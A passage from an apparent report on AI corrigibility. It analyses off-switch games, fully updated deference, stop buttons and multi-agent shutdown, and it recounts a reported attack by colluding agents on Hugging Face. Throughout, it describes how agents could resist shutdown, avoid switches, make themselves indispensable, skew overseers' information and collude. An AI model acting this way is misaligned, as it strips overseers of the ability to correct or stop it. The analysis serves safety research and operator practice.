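In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, the tested agent did better than the untested one when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The safeguard is simple, and it fails safely, because the agent becomes more obedient if the overseer orders something senseless by mistake. But ten orders are unlikely to reveal a missing feature that matters in only one job in a thousand. The test also depends on a property of the maximum-likelihood agent, and Milli and colleagues don't know of an equally simple property for the theoretically optimal agent.

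The larger gap for an operator is that the results don't cover an agent with an incentive to keep running in order to learn. In the simulations, the rounds are independent and the run continues whatever the agent does, so no order would stop the agent from learning more.

### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that this case defeats reward uncertainty as a source of corrigibility. The original statement, Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, describes an agent that considers three candidate goals equally likely. When it pursues the first and sees its programmers approaching the off switch, it concludes that the first goal was wrong and assigns 50% to each of the other two.

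Suppose a compromise between the possible goals would score 40, whichever goal is right. If the agent lets itself be switched off, the programmers will pursue the right goal and score 60. The agent could score 100 if it knew which goal was right, but it doesn't, so it prefers being switched off to compromising. So far, the argument for reward uncertainty works, even though the agent is more capable than the programmers.

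But the agent can also avoid the shutdown, gather evidence until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal. As long as this lowers its payoff by less than 40, it beats being off. Once the agent has learned everything it expects to learn, it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee that point, it also has a reason to protect itself now, while it is still uncertain. The off-switch game leaves out this option, so its Δ overstates how much the agent gains by waiting.

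Making the agent believe that it can't find out which goal is right would not close off that option, as Arbital explains. The agent defers only because it thinks that what people do depends on the right goal, and if it thinks that, it can learn the goal by watching them. If it thought their behaviour didn't depend on the right goal, it would have no reason to trust their decision to switch it off either. It would pursue the average of the candidate goals as though that were a fixed goal.

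The usual reply is that an agent no longer needs an off switch once it knows what people want and acts on it, because a stop order would then be a mistake. Stuart Russell defended a version of this in an exchange with Yudkowsky published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He described an agent that starts with a broad prior and converges gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission as it does. It could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior had ruled out all the decent ones. If the prior ruled out the true goal but included one that delivered 99.9% of the value, people would probably still be far better off than on their own.

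Russell also pointed out that "do nothing and keep observing" is itself an action. Unless the agent is sure that observing is harmless, it has the usual reason to propose this first and accept a refusal. This is a fair point about an agent that occupies a scarce computing cluster while it investigates, because its overseers might well object.

Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops exploring when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people can currently write down to lead the agent to settle on something far from human values. If somebody did find the right rule, the agent wouldn't need correcting, but it would still refuse correction, so a mistake in the rule would be permanent. Astral Codex Ten identifies the crux as whether the agent could end up with a wrong model that it can't correct.

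Russell's reply needs several things to be true:

- The agent's prior includes what people want, or something close enough that optimising for it does little damage.
- The available evidence can distinguish that from the alternatives.
- The agent understands how people make mistakes, so that it doesn't dismiss a sincere objection as an error.
- It updates correctly, and its code does what its designers intended.
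- It knows the relevant facts as well as the relevant preferences.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the last condition in a footnote. An agent that knows a person's preferences exactly may still lack a fact that she has, and so choose an action that she knows would be disastrous. This is grounds for some optimism about research agents, because each new task brings new facts that the agent could get wrong. *The Veto Variable* similarly argues that an agent will treat human override as a drawback only if it is settled about its own competence as well as its goal. An agent that expects to introduce bugs has a reason to keep a person around who can catch them, even if it has nothing left to learn about what that person wants.

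Confidence removes an agent's incentive to allow shutdown, whether or not the confidence is justified. Russell is right about an agent with correct beliefs, but operators want an off switch mainly for agents whose beliefs are wrong. Milli and colleagues' missing-feature agent is a small working example. It keeps learning from the human's orders, but its model can't represent part of what she cares about, so it disobeys orders it should have followed.

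Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for an agent that can easily evade shutdown, learn what people want with little effort and then far outperform them. A research agent with a bounded task may not be able to do any of these things. Its best source of information about its overseers is often the overseers themselves, who will become less helpful if it resists them. But an operator shouldn't rely too heavily on this. Arbital suggests that the agent needs only high human-level reasoning, and perhaps less, to foresee that it will later have no reason to defer.

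### When the agent can learn elsewhere

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that an agent with sources of information besides the overseer may prefer to consult those and decide for itself.

Suppose the agent that wants to clear the disk can read the access logs, which show whether anybody still needs the data. The logs are wrong 3% of the time, so acting on them is worth 9 − 13 × 0.03, or about 8.6. Waiting for an overseer who is wrong 10% of the time is worth 7.7. If those are the only two choices, the agent gains about 0.9 by relying on the logs.

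The agent also has no reason to ask her after reading the logs. If they show that nobody needs the data, the chance of harm falls to 0.3%, and asking is worthwhile only if she is wrong less than 1.4% of the time. If they show that somebody does need it, the agent will drop the job unless she can tell it otherwise, and asking is worthwhile only if she is wrong less than 6.5% of the time. Once the agent has access to a single log file, it therefore stops asking about these jobs, though it previously asked about every one.

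A competent assistant should read logs, and this creates no conflict if the agent can read them while its switch still works. The conflict arises when a stop order might come before the agent finishes reading, because disabling the switch would preserve its chance to find out whether the overseer was right.

Operators can reduce this pressure by letting the agent consult its sources before it proposes anything, and by showing the overseer the same evidence. In this example, waiting for her decision would be better than acting on the logs only if her error rate fell below 3%, which is plausible if she reads the logs too and knows things they don't contain. Taking the logs away from the agent would also restore its reason to ask her, but it would make the agent a worse research assistant.

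### What to record during a run

Since an agent can lose its incentive through ordinary learning, a calculation made at launch has to come with records that show whether its assumptions still hold. An assessor should keep:

1. each proposal, with the agent's estimate of the chance of harm *before* it hears the answer;
2. the overseer's decision and how long it took;
3. the actions that the agent took without asking, grouped by type;
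4. what actually happened in a random sample of both groups, according to somebody who didn't approve them;
5. what the agent did after each refusal, including whether it reached the same result by another route;
6. changes in the mix of tasks, the agent's instructions, its sources of information and the cost of waiting.

The agent might be asking fewer questions only because it has less to do, which the third item would show, or because the tasks have become easier, which the sixth would show.

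Suppose an agent faces 100 jobs, of which 10 are harmful, and its overseer makes no mistakes. Twenty are risky, each with a 46% chance of harm, and the other 80 each have a 1% chance. At first the agent asks about all 100 jobs, but later it asks about only 20.

| What the agent asks about | Refusals, as a share of questions | Harmful jobs run without asking |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 jobs | 10% | 0 |
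| The 20 risky jobs | 46% | 0.8 |
| 20 jobs at random | 10% | 8 |

The number of questions falls by the same amount in both cases, but the refusal rate rises only if the agent has learned which jobs are risky. The assessor should therefore look at both measures together. If an agent asks less and its overseer refuses a larger share of what it does ask, it is probably becoming more selective. If the refusal rate stays the same, the agent may be asking less for reasons unrelated to risk.

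Selective asking worked in an experiment in *The Oversight Game*. An agent on a simulated grid learned to ask near lava and act alone elsewhere, while a simulated overseer learned to intervene in the same places. The agent reached its goal without touching the lava, even though the overseer had no information about the goal and only picked random moves that avoided immediate danger. But the designers knew that lava was the hazard and built a penalty for it into the reward. A research agent might learn to ask about the hazards its designers thought of and never ask about the others.

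A falling refusal rate is hard to interpret because some refusals are mistakes. Suppose the overseer is wrong 2% of the time and the agent asks her about every job. When 10% of the jobs are harmful, she refuses 11.6% of them. When only 1% are harmful, she refuses about 3%, and two-thirds of those refusals are mistakes. However good the agent becomes, the refusal rate can't fall much below her rate of wrongful refusals. If it does, she has become more accurate or has started approving jobs without reading them.

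The agent may also have influenced the overseer. *The Veto Variable* argues that an agent with a settled goal can gain by making an override less likely, and that it can do this without harming anybody, for instance by making itself indispensable. Neth mentions that an agent might make people's preferences easier to satisfy. Either would reduce the number of corrections, which would look like improvement in the records. Someone who hasn't spent the past two weeks working with the agent should therefore judge the sample of outcomes.

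That sample is also the only direct check on the actions the agent takes without asking, and it has to be large. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of these actions do harm, an assessor must check about 300 chosen at random and find no harm in any of them. For a limit of 0.1%, the same test takes about 3,000. A two-week run may not contain 3,000 comparable actions, and if it does, someone needs time to check them.

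## Checking agents that know more than their overseers or work in groups

An overseer can only correct mistakes she can see. After a few days on a project, a research agent may have read thousands of files that she has never opened, while she knows about plans and promises that nobody wrote down. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, extends the original off-switch game to cases where the agent and the human each see only part of the situation. Even when both want the same outcome, asking carries no penalty, and the human makes the best decision her information allows, the agent sometimes does better by not asking her.

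### The file-deletion example

A human wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant gets some code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which it has. Running the code is worth:

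| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code on a version 2.0 computer only fails to delete the files.

Suppose the assistant always waits for her decision but can't tell her which code it has, and the four combinations of version and code are equally likely. On version 1.0, approving yields +3 or −5, an average of −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it yields −1 or +5, an average of 2, so she approves. Always waiting therefore yields an average of (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

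Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. She still approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0, but both choices are now right because a request means the code is modern. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is higher than under any other joint policy.

The human is perfectly rational, but the right answer depends on two facts and a bare request gives her only one. With modern code, Δ is +2.5. With legacy code, Δ is −1.5, because running it is worth 1 on average and waiting is worth −0.5. Waiting does worse because she approves only on the version where the code fails. An assessor who compared always waiting (1) with always running (0.5) would get a single Δ of +0.5 and wrongly conclude that the assistant has a reason to ask every time. The refusal rate wouldn't reveal the problem either, since she refuses half of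 all requests under both policies.

Garber and colleagues argue that this is still a concern even though the human gets more, because the payoffs may not capture everything she cares about. The payoffs may also be wrong. If a failed legacy run really loses 9 points instead of 1, the policy that looked best loses a quarter of a point per job.

### Who can safely decide

The answer is simple at two extremes. If the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows, there is an optimal policy in which the agent always waits, and if the agent knows everything relevant that she knows, there is one in which it never waits. Whoever decides must know at least as much about the situation as the other party, but needn't know all of it. The original game is at the safe extreme, where the agent always waits, because the human knows her own preferences and the agent has no private information.

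Communication can lead the assistant to defer always or never. If the assistant tells the human which code it has and waits, the average payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the most that anyone could get. But if she tells the assistant which version she runs, it can also get 2 by deciding alone, so it has no reason to ask. A thorough briefing therefore weakens a research agent's reason to defer, as does access to a machine where the agent can look up the version itself.

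### Changes that can backfire

Garber and colleagues found that, between the extremes, an agent does not always ask more when the human learns more or when the agent itself knows less.

**Telling the human more.** In a variant of the file game, there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
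| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of her version number, she refuses on 1.0 and 1.1 and approves on 2.0. The assistant asks about both types, and the average is 1. If she sees the full number, under the best policy she also approves on 1.1. That is right for type B, but for type A she is now wrong on both 1.0 and 1.1. The assistant therefore runs type A without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. If it still asked about both types, the average would be 7/6.

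Telling an agent less can make it ask its user for permission less often. Suppose a bug-fixing assistant can see whether a codebase has few, some or many bugs, each equally likely. Its user is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. With few, some and many bugs, letting the assistant fix everything is worth 2, 3 and 4 to a novice and −4, −1 and 2 to an expert. The assistant asks when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many, because that helps either user. If it can't distinguish some from many, going ahead in those cases is worth 2 on average and asking is worth 1.75, so it asks only when there are few bugs, which is one-third of cases instead of two-thirds.

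**Adding limited communication.** Suppose an agent has made one of three findings, its overseer is in one of four situations, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| Overseer's situation | Finding 1 | Finding 2 | Finding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| b | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| c | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| d | +20 | +20 | +20 |

If the agent cannot describe its finding, it always asks. The overseer approves only in situation d, and the average payoff is 5. If the agent can attach one of two labels to each request, its best policy is to use one label for finding 1 and the other for finding 2, and to act without asking on finding 3. This gives an average of about 6.6, compared with 6.5 for asking about everything and using one label for two findings. A third label restores full deference and raises the average to 6.9. (The +3 is a small change to the published example, whose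 payoffs leave the two policies tied when there are two labels.) If finding 3 is made more common and the payoffs are scaled to match, adding a single label can take the agent from always asking to almost never asking.

In several of these cases, as in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, the overseer learns something from the request itself. An agent that asks only when it sees a hazard reveals the hazard by asking, but if it also asks when there is none, the overseer can't tell whether there is a hazard and may shut down a good proposal.

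Real overseers often don't consider what an agent's request implies, so Garber and colleagues also model a human who decides only from her own information. Telling her more, or telling the agent less, can still make the agent defer less. Telling her more can even make the outcome worse. In one example the average outcome falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so an agent that could choose what she sees would have a reason to keep her less informed.

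When both sides respond in the best way, extra information or communication never lowers the average payoff, so these results are not a reason to withhold information from overseers. They do show that partially improving what the overseer knows does not necessarily make the agent defer more. The examples are constructed, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

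### What a research agent has to report

Suppose a research agent has read 5,000 files and proposes deleting an old directory of trained models. Its overseer has read none of the files, but she knows that a colleague plans to reuse one of last year's experiments. The agent knows which experiments the directory contains but doesn't know about the colleague's plan. To reach the safe extreme, the agent has to give her every fact that could change her decision, including facts that matter only because of something it doesn't know, such as that plan. She doesn't have to read all 5,000 files.

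That is a demanding standard. Ten independent yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, so a rating of low, medium or high risk has to put hundreds of different situations under one label. Reports that bring the case closer to the safe extreme contain:

- specific facts, such as "this is the only copy of the March experiment", which she can combine with what she knows;
- the file behind each fact, so she can check any that surprise her;
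- what the agent hasn't read or couldn't establish;
- the kinds of action the agent takes without asking, because otherwise she can't tell what a request implies.

A recommendation or a risk score can't do the same job, because the agent has already averaged over the things that only the overseer knows. The assistant with legacy code could truthfully report an expected gain of 1, but an overseer who approved because of that number would also approve on version 2.0, where the code fails. Sending her all of the agent's notes doesn't help if she has no time to read them, since the result depends on what she knows. Giving her more background on her own side of the problem can make the outcome worse, as the full version number did, and so can restricting what the agent reads.

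A reviewer can test the agent's reports by deciding a sample of proposals twice, first from the report alone and then after studying the underlying files. If her decisions often change, the reports are leaving out something that matters. Like the sample of outcomes from a run, this sample should include actions the agent took without asking, which in the file game are all the legacy jobs.

### Agents that wait alone but not together

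Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that agents may not have a reason to wait as a group, even if each has one when tested separately. In their model, several agents play the off-switch game with a shared overseer, and all the agents choose at the same time. The true payoff is the same for everyone, but the agents may have different beliefs about it.

They call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when every other agent is off. A group is corrigible if everybody waiting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone, and if no other such equilibrium has an agent that strictly prefers not to wait. (They consider only equilibria in which agents don't randomise.)

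For a single agent, they derive an exact threshold. If its belief about U is normal, with mean μ and variance σ², and the overseer is noisily rational with noise β, the agent gains by waiting or breaks even exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/2β

Their worked example is a firm with two advertising campaigns, each run by its own agent. If both campaigns run, the budget split makes the joint profit 0.4 times the first campaign's profit plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects a profit of 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's. The variances and β are all 1, so the threshold is 0.5. Since 0.48 is just below that, each agent would wait if it were alone. Each cell below gives agent 1's expected payoff, then agent 2's.

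| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Once it does, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and only 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Agent 1 now expects to lose 0.10, but it would expect to lose 0.18 if it went back to waiting, because the manager might then run only the other campaign. The only equilibrium is for both to launch, although each agent expects less from that than from both waiting.

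In another test from Agrawal and colleagues, an assessor replaces the value of each agent's action with what the action adds if the other agent goes ahead. If campaign 2 is running, launching campaign 1 adds 0.4 times the difference between the two profits. Agent 1 expects this to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384, with a variance of 0.32 if its beliefs about the two profits are independent. Agent 1 fails because 0.384 is well above the resulting threshold of 0.16. If the agents expected +m from their own campaigns and −m from each other's, agent 1 would pass only with m at 0.2 or below, instead of 0.5.

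When payoffs are additive, an agent's action adds the same amount whatever the others do, so a group of any size is corrigible exactly when each member is. This is a good reason to give research agents separate datasets and fixed shares of computing time. Payoffs are not additive when two agents edit the same code or compete for the same processors.

Agrawal and colleagues call the additive result "knife-edge", which overstates its fragility for any particular pair of agents. In one of their examples, an agent expects 0.4 from its action, and the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. This raises the agent's expected value to 0.55, above the threshold of 0.5. An agent that expected 0.3 would reach only 0.45 and stay below the threshold. If every agent strictly prefers to wait, a small enough interaction won't change that, so an assessor needs to know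 the size of each agent's Δ as well as its sign.

The failure also depends on human error. An overseer who made no mistakes would pick the best available combination, so an agent would never lose by waiting, whatever the other agents did. Garber and colleagues' problem arises even when the overseer makes no mistakes.

An earlier version of Agrawal and colleagues' paper has a case with a wider margin. Two nations' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. If the other system were off, each would get 5 from waiting and 4 from acting. With both on, each gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act, but a system that waits while the other acts gets only 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so each system's best choice is whatever it expects the other to do. The numbers are illustrative, but the case shows that agents with a clear individual reason to wait can still both act, and do worse,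 if they expect each other to act.

### A group model in which agents disagree about less

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) had already extended the off-switch game to two agents in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*. Each agent chooses between two actions or lets the human choose for it. The human picks the better action with probability p and the worse one otherwise. The agents share one belief about which of two games they are playing, whereas Agrawal and colleagues let each agent have its own. The paper also defines success more strictly, requiring that the game have only one equilibrium and that both agents let the human choose in it.

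When each agent's best action doesn't depend on what the other does, the agents are, unsurprisingly, more willing to ask a more rational human. This is the case for two industrial robots that don't know which resource to process. But if the agents might instead be playing a game like rock-paper-scissors, where the best action depends on what the other does, an agent with certain beliefs becomes more likely to ask as the human becomes *less* rational. Dable-Heath and colleagues treat this as emergent behaviour and don't offer a detailed mechanism. A rise in questions from a group of agents therefore isn't good evidence that they consider their overseer rational.

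Dable-Heath and colleagues also model a cybersecurity agent that defends a network against an adversary. As in the original game, the defender asks a fully rational human if it is at all uncertain about the relevant payoffs, and asking a human who picks at random is never better than acting alone. But the human sees the adversary's move before she answers, so asking gives the defender information it couldn't otherwise use. This favours asking, but the advantage wouldn't hold with an overseer who reads the alert an hour later. They expect deference to weaken as the number of adversaries and possible actions grows, because the agent then learns less from the human's answer.

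### What the models leave out

Garber and colleagues' game omits human error, the effort of getting feedback, and repeated decisions, each of which would reduce deference in the file example. Suppose the assistant has legacy code and can tell the human so. Waiting is then worth 1.5 and running the code is worth 1, so Δ is 0.5. If writing the note and getting an answer lowers the payoff by more than 0.5, or if she is wrong more than 25% of the time, the assistant does better by running the code without asking. When decisions repeat, a single answer can remove the incentive to ask. The first time she answers a request to run modern code, she reveals which version she has. If she keeps the same computer, the assistant then knows everything she does and has no reason to ask again.

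*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. It gets the agent to defer by adding separate utilities to the agent's objective, so it doesn't show that uncertainty about preferences would be enough.

The group models include human error but assume the overseer knows the true value of every option. They cover only one round of decisions, and feedback is free. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, agents can't communicate, commit to waiting or learn from each other, and they have only one overseer. Dable-Heath and colleagues warn that agents that learn might "learn their way out" of the conditions under which they ask. Neither model includes agents that protect one another from shutdown, as language models have done in experiments, or a large group acting together, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

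A team of research agents is likely to have both problems, since each agent has read different files and their work overlaps. No model here covers that combination. Even with one agent, finding the best joint policy is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The calculation is much easier if the overseer decides only from her own information, because her decisions are then fixed and the assessor only has to work out the agent's best response. The assessor should do this separately for each important thing the agent might know, then repeat it assuming the other agents go ahead.

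## Choosing between the incentive and a mechanical switch

An operator who can't be sure that Δ will stay positive may prefer a switch that stops the agent whatever it believes. Which of the two to rely on depends on what the stop has to achieve. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set three conditions that apply whether or not the agent cooperates:

- Obedience: if the overseer asks the agent to shut down, it does, and so does every agent it has started.
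- Vigilance: she asks whenever, on the information she has, letting it continue would be worse than stopping it.
- Caution: shutting the agent down leaves people no worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline, such as never having started it.

An agent that meets all three does no harm on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the overseer asks the agent to stop, and it does. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The average outcome is therefore at least as good as if the agent stopped every time, and caution means that stopping every time does no harm.

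Obedience in this sense includes how the agent would respond to requests that nobody makes. An agent may comply with every order it receives during a deployment only because none comes at a moment when it would refuse. Vigilance depends on the overseer as well as the agent, so a test with an attentive expert doesn't show what will happen under a busy manager. An overseer who knows very little can still be vigilant by constantly asking for shutdowns, but then she gets no work out of the agent.

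An assessor can check all this from behaviour, without knowing whether the agent calculates expected values. But the conditions permit some manipulation. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an agent cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant overseer would still rather keep it running.

They also admit that the conditions require constant supervision. For unsupervised agents, they propose "shutdown alignment" instead, which means that the agent stops whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, whether or not anyone asks it to. This is a weak form of control, because an agent could manipulate its user, do the opposite of what she then ordered and still count as shutdown-aligned, as long as it had worked out what she really wanted.

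A mechanical switch can stop an agent without its cooperation, as long as the switch reaches every copy of the agent and every other agent it started. The switch doesn't help the overseer notice trouble, and it may make the stop more damaging.

### An agent halfway through an irreversible job

Suppose an agent is converting a laboratory's only copy of its records to a new format. A correct conversion is worth 10, and one that corrupts the records is worth −50. If somebody ends the agent's processes halfway, half the records will be in each format and no program will be able to read them. The off-switch game gives switching the agent off a value of 0, but here, switching it off halfway is worth −30.

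At the halfway point, the overseer sees an odd error and puts the chance of corruption at 50%. Letting the agent continue is worth −20 on average and stopping it is worth −30, so a vigilant overseer lets it continue, and the agent never receives an order to stop. She would stop it only if she put the chance of corruption above two-thirds. If the agent had worked on a copy, stopping would lose nothing, and she would stop it at any chance above one-sixth.

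Carey and Everitt added caution because an agent could otherwise escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. The agent in this example has become indispensable unintentionally. The operator therefore has to check for caution before the job starts, while they can still make a copy. Since caution is an average, the operator should also check the worst moment. A job could pass on average if it is safe to interrupt for ten hours but not during the final minute, when the new records replace the old ones. The agent should ask for approval just before that minute.

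Older industries have the same problem. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous technologies, compares AI agents with escalators, chemical plants and railways. Pressing the red button on an escalator is generally safe, but stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the release the stop was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. For the records job, the equivalent might be a script that restores the originals. If people can't tell how far the agent has got, a clean stop requires either its cooperation or a log that it keeps as it works.

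### What happens when the reward function is wrong

The off-switch theorems assume that the agent's designers have described the problem correctly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens if they haven't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which an agent tries to serve a person's goals while learning them from what she does.)

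In Carey's games, an agent chooses between a safe job, always worth 1, and a risky job, worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. The overseer knows which value the risky job has, and the agent has to infer it from her orders. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the agent's reward function makes it score the −50 outcome as +54. A faulty agent therefore expects at least 2 from the risky job and takes it whatever the overseer orders.

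The agent is faulty and the risky job harmful in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the overseer loses on average even if she gives the best possible orders. Carey then adds a stop button that works after the agent has started the risky job but before the loss occurs. With the best orders in each game, the payoffs imply these values:

| Game | Average value |
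|---|---|
| No stop button | −1.05 |
| A button that the agent can ignore | −1.05 |
| A button that the agent has to obey | 1.45 |
| A button that it has to obey but can avoid | −1.05 |

A stop button that the agent can choose to ignore changes nothing, because the faulty agent is sure the job is good and treats the stop order as a human mistake. If the designers hard-code the agent to obey, the human can order the safe job and then order a stop. A working agent then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, which gives Carey's expected payoff of 0.9. The table lists 1.45 because the human can also let the risky job run when she knows it is good.

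The loss returns if the agent can reach the same result without passing through the state where the button works. The agent assumes that the overseer gives a random order up to 1% of the time, so passing the button carries a small risk of being shut down for no reason. That risk is enough to make it take the other route.

Carey also tries changing the rewards. If the agent gets a large reward for shutting down, it shuts itself down even when it is working properly, and the game is worth nothing. Utility indifference, which compensates the agent for exactly what it loses by stopping, fails if the agent can gain anything by avoiding the button.

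Real switches are seldom perfectly reliable or perfectly useless. If s is the probability that a stop works when the overseer needs it, the value of the game with the best orders is

2.5s − 1.05

The game is therefore worth playing for the overseer only if s is above 42%. A stop works only if she both notices the problem in time and has a switch the agent can't avoid. If these two conditions are independent and each has a 60% chance, s is 36% and she loses on average.

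A defender of reward uncertainty could object that Carey's agent isn't uncertain enough, because it gives no probability to a sign error. Suppose the overseer gives a random order 1% of the time and a third of those are stop orders. The chance of a mistaken stop is then about 0.33%, so an agent that put even a 0.4% chance on a sign error would obey.

It would have solved this particular problem, but a designer who anticipates a sign error will probably just correct the error. Carey argues that a wrong prior or a badly chosen discount rate (how much the agent cares about later rewards) can cause similar trouble. To be safe against all such errors, the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. No real system can reason over every possible world and every possible set of values, so designers have to use approximations, which also contain mistakes.

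Testing the agent's model doesn't guarantee that it will obey stop orders either. Carey describes an agent that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It predicts every order perfectly, so it passes Milli and colleagues' test for missing features, but it performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the agent ignores every stop order.

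Carey concludes that developers should build a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that overrides the rest of the system. The agent should have a slight incentive to keep the module and none to remove, damage or ignore it. Carey thinks this is feasible within the CIRL framework but doesn't build such a module.

### When a switch is enough

The games support requiring a mechanical switch in every deployment, because nobody can rule out errors in the agent's beliefs. They also support adding an incentive if the agent can influence the switch, if people would notice trouble too late, or if an abrupt stop would do damage.

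A mechanical stop also works whether or not a language-model agent has a Δ. Perez points out that a language model only produces text. To send an email, the model outputs a request, which ordinary software with access to the account carries out. An operator can stop that software by revoking its password, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model writes next.

The rule gives different answers for three research deployments.

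| Deployment | Can the agent influence the switch? | Will people notice in time? | Is an abrupt stop safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training small models in an isolated account | No | Usually | Yes |
| Administering a computing cluster | Yes | Sometimes | Usually |
| Running a chemistry robot overnight | No | Rarely | No |

In the isolated account, the agent has a fixed budget and saves its work every hour. A mechanical switch is enough, because closing the account loses at most an hour's work. It hardly matters if the agent's incentive disappears on the third day. The operator can also make the agent stop by default. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends access credentials that expire. If they last eight hours, somebody has to renew them about 21 times a week, or the agent loses access. This only helps if the person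 renewing them looks at what the agent has been doing.

The cluster administrator agent installs software, grants permissions and starts other agents, perhaps on the same machines it runs on. An incentive not to interfere with the switch would be valuable here, but the agent can avoid the switch, as in Carey's avoidable button case. If the agent has the wrong goal, this incentive may fail at the same time as its judgement. The operator should first move the switch to an account the agent has no rights over, and prevent the agent from granting itself new rights.

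A mechanical switch still leaves the agent some influence, because the agent may write the reports the overseer uses to decide whether to stop it. An agent that values her decision has a reason to report accurately, but a faulty agent may not, so she also needs records that the agent can't edit.

The chemistry robot is the best case for an incentive. Suppose a reaction takes ten minutes to get out of control and the overseer checks it every four hours. She has about a 4% chance of looking during those ten minutes, so a switch that depends on her noticing is almost useless. Cutting the power would also be dangerous if it turned off the cooling. An agent that asks before a doubtful step lets her refuse while refusing is still harmless.

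Even here, mechanical controls can handle many of the known hazards. Software can require approval before any heating step, and a separate controller can run the cooling steps in the right order. The incentive matters for hazards that nobody listed in advance. But if the agent has a question at three in the morning and the overseer wakes at seven, the delay may make Δ negative. The easiest solution may be to run the risky steps during the day.

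If an agent can defeat every available switch and its operator can't rule out a serious error in its goals, adding an incentive doesn't make it safe. The operator should reduce what the agent can reach or not run it. A compulsory stop also has a weakness, because an agent that has to obey every stop order will obey a forged one.

### Stops in practice

According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company's agents were trying to solve cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been communicating and that about 700 joined the attack, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*.

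The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without knowing where it came from, as Perez recounts, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after it ended. The failure was therefore one of vigilance, because an operator can't send a stop order or pull a plug if it doesn't know its agents are carrying out an attack.

OpenAI could have noticed the problem earlier, since its report also describes unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage that agents caused in early July. The company says its production guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe. That is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own assessment, and it implies that the tests ran with less protection than the products.

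The incident also shows why an operator should check whether an agent's work has ended. Homeland Security News Wire suggests a suitable standard. After a stop order, the agent can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything, even when it works in a team, so stopping 699 of 700 attackers would not be enough.

In a different case the month before, the switch worked but stopped far more than required. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to Perez, the company couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages and redeployed Fable 5 globally on 1 July, after training a filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order. Operators of research agents could face the same problem if they can only shut down a whole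 cluster.

Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after filtering, nobody stopped the system. For informational and economic harms, such as fraud and biased risk scores, people mostly lacked clear authority to intervene. For physical harms and agentic systems, they mostly lacked the technical means. The 80% figure probably makes stops look rarer than they are, because a stop that prevents all harm is unlikely to appear in a database of harms. The difference between the two groups is more useful, since it suggests that people will need the technical means to stop an agent as well as the authority to do so.

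### The argument for external layers

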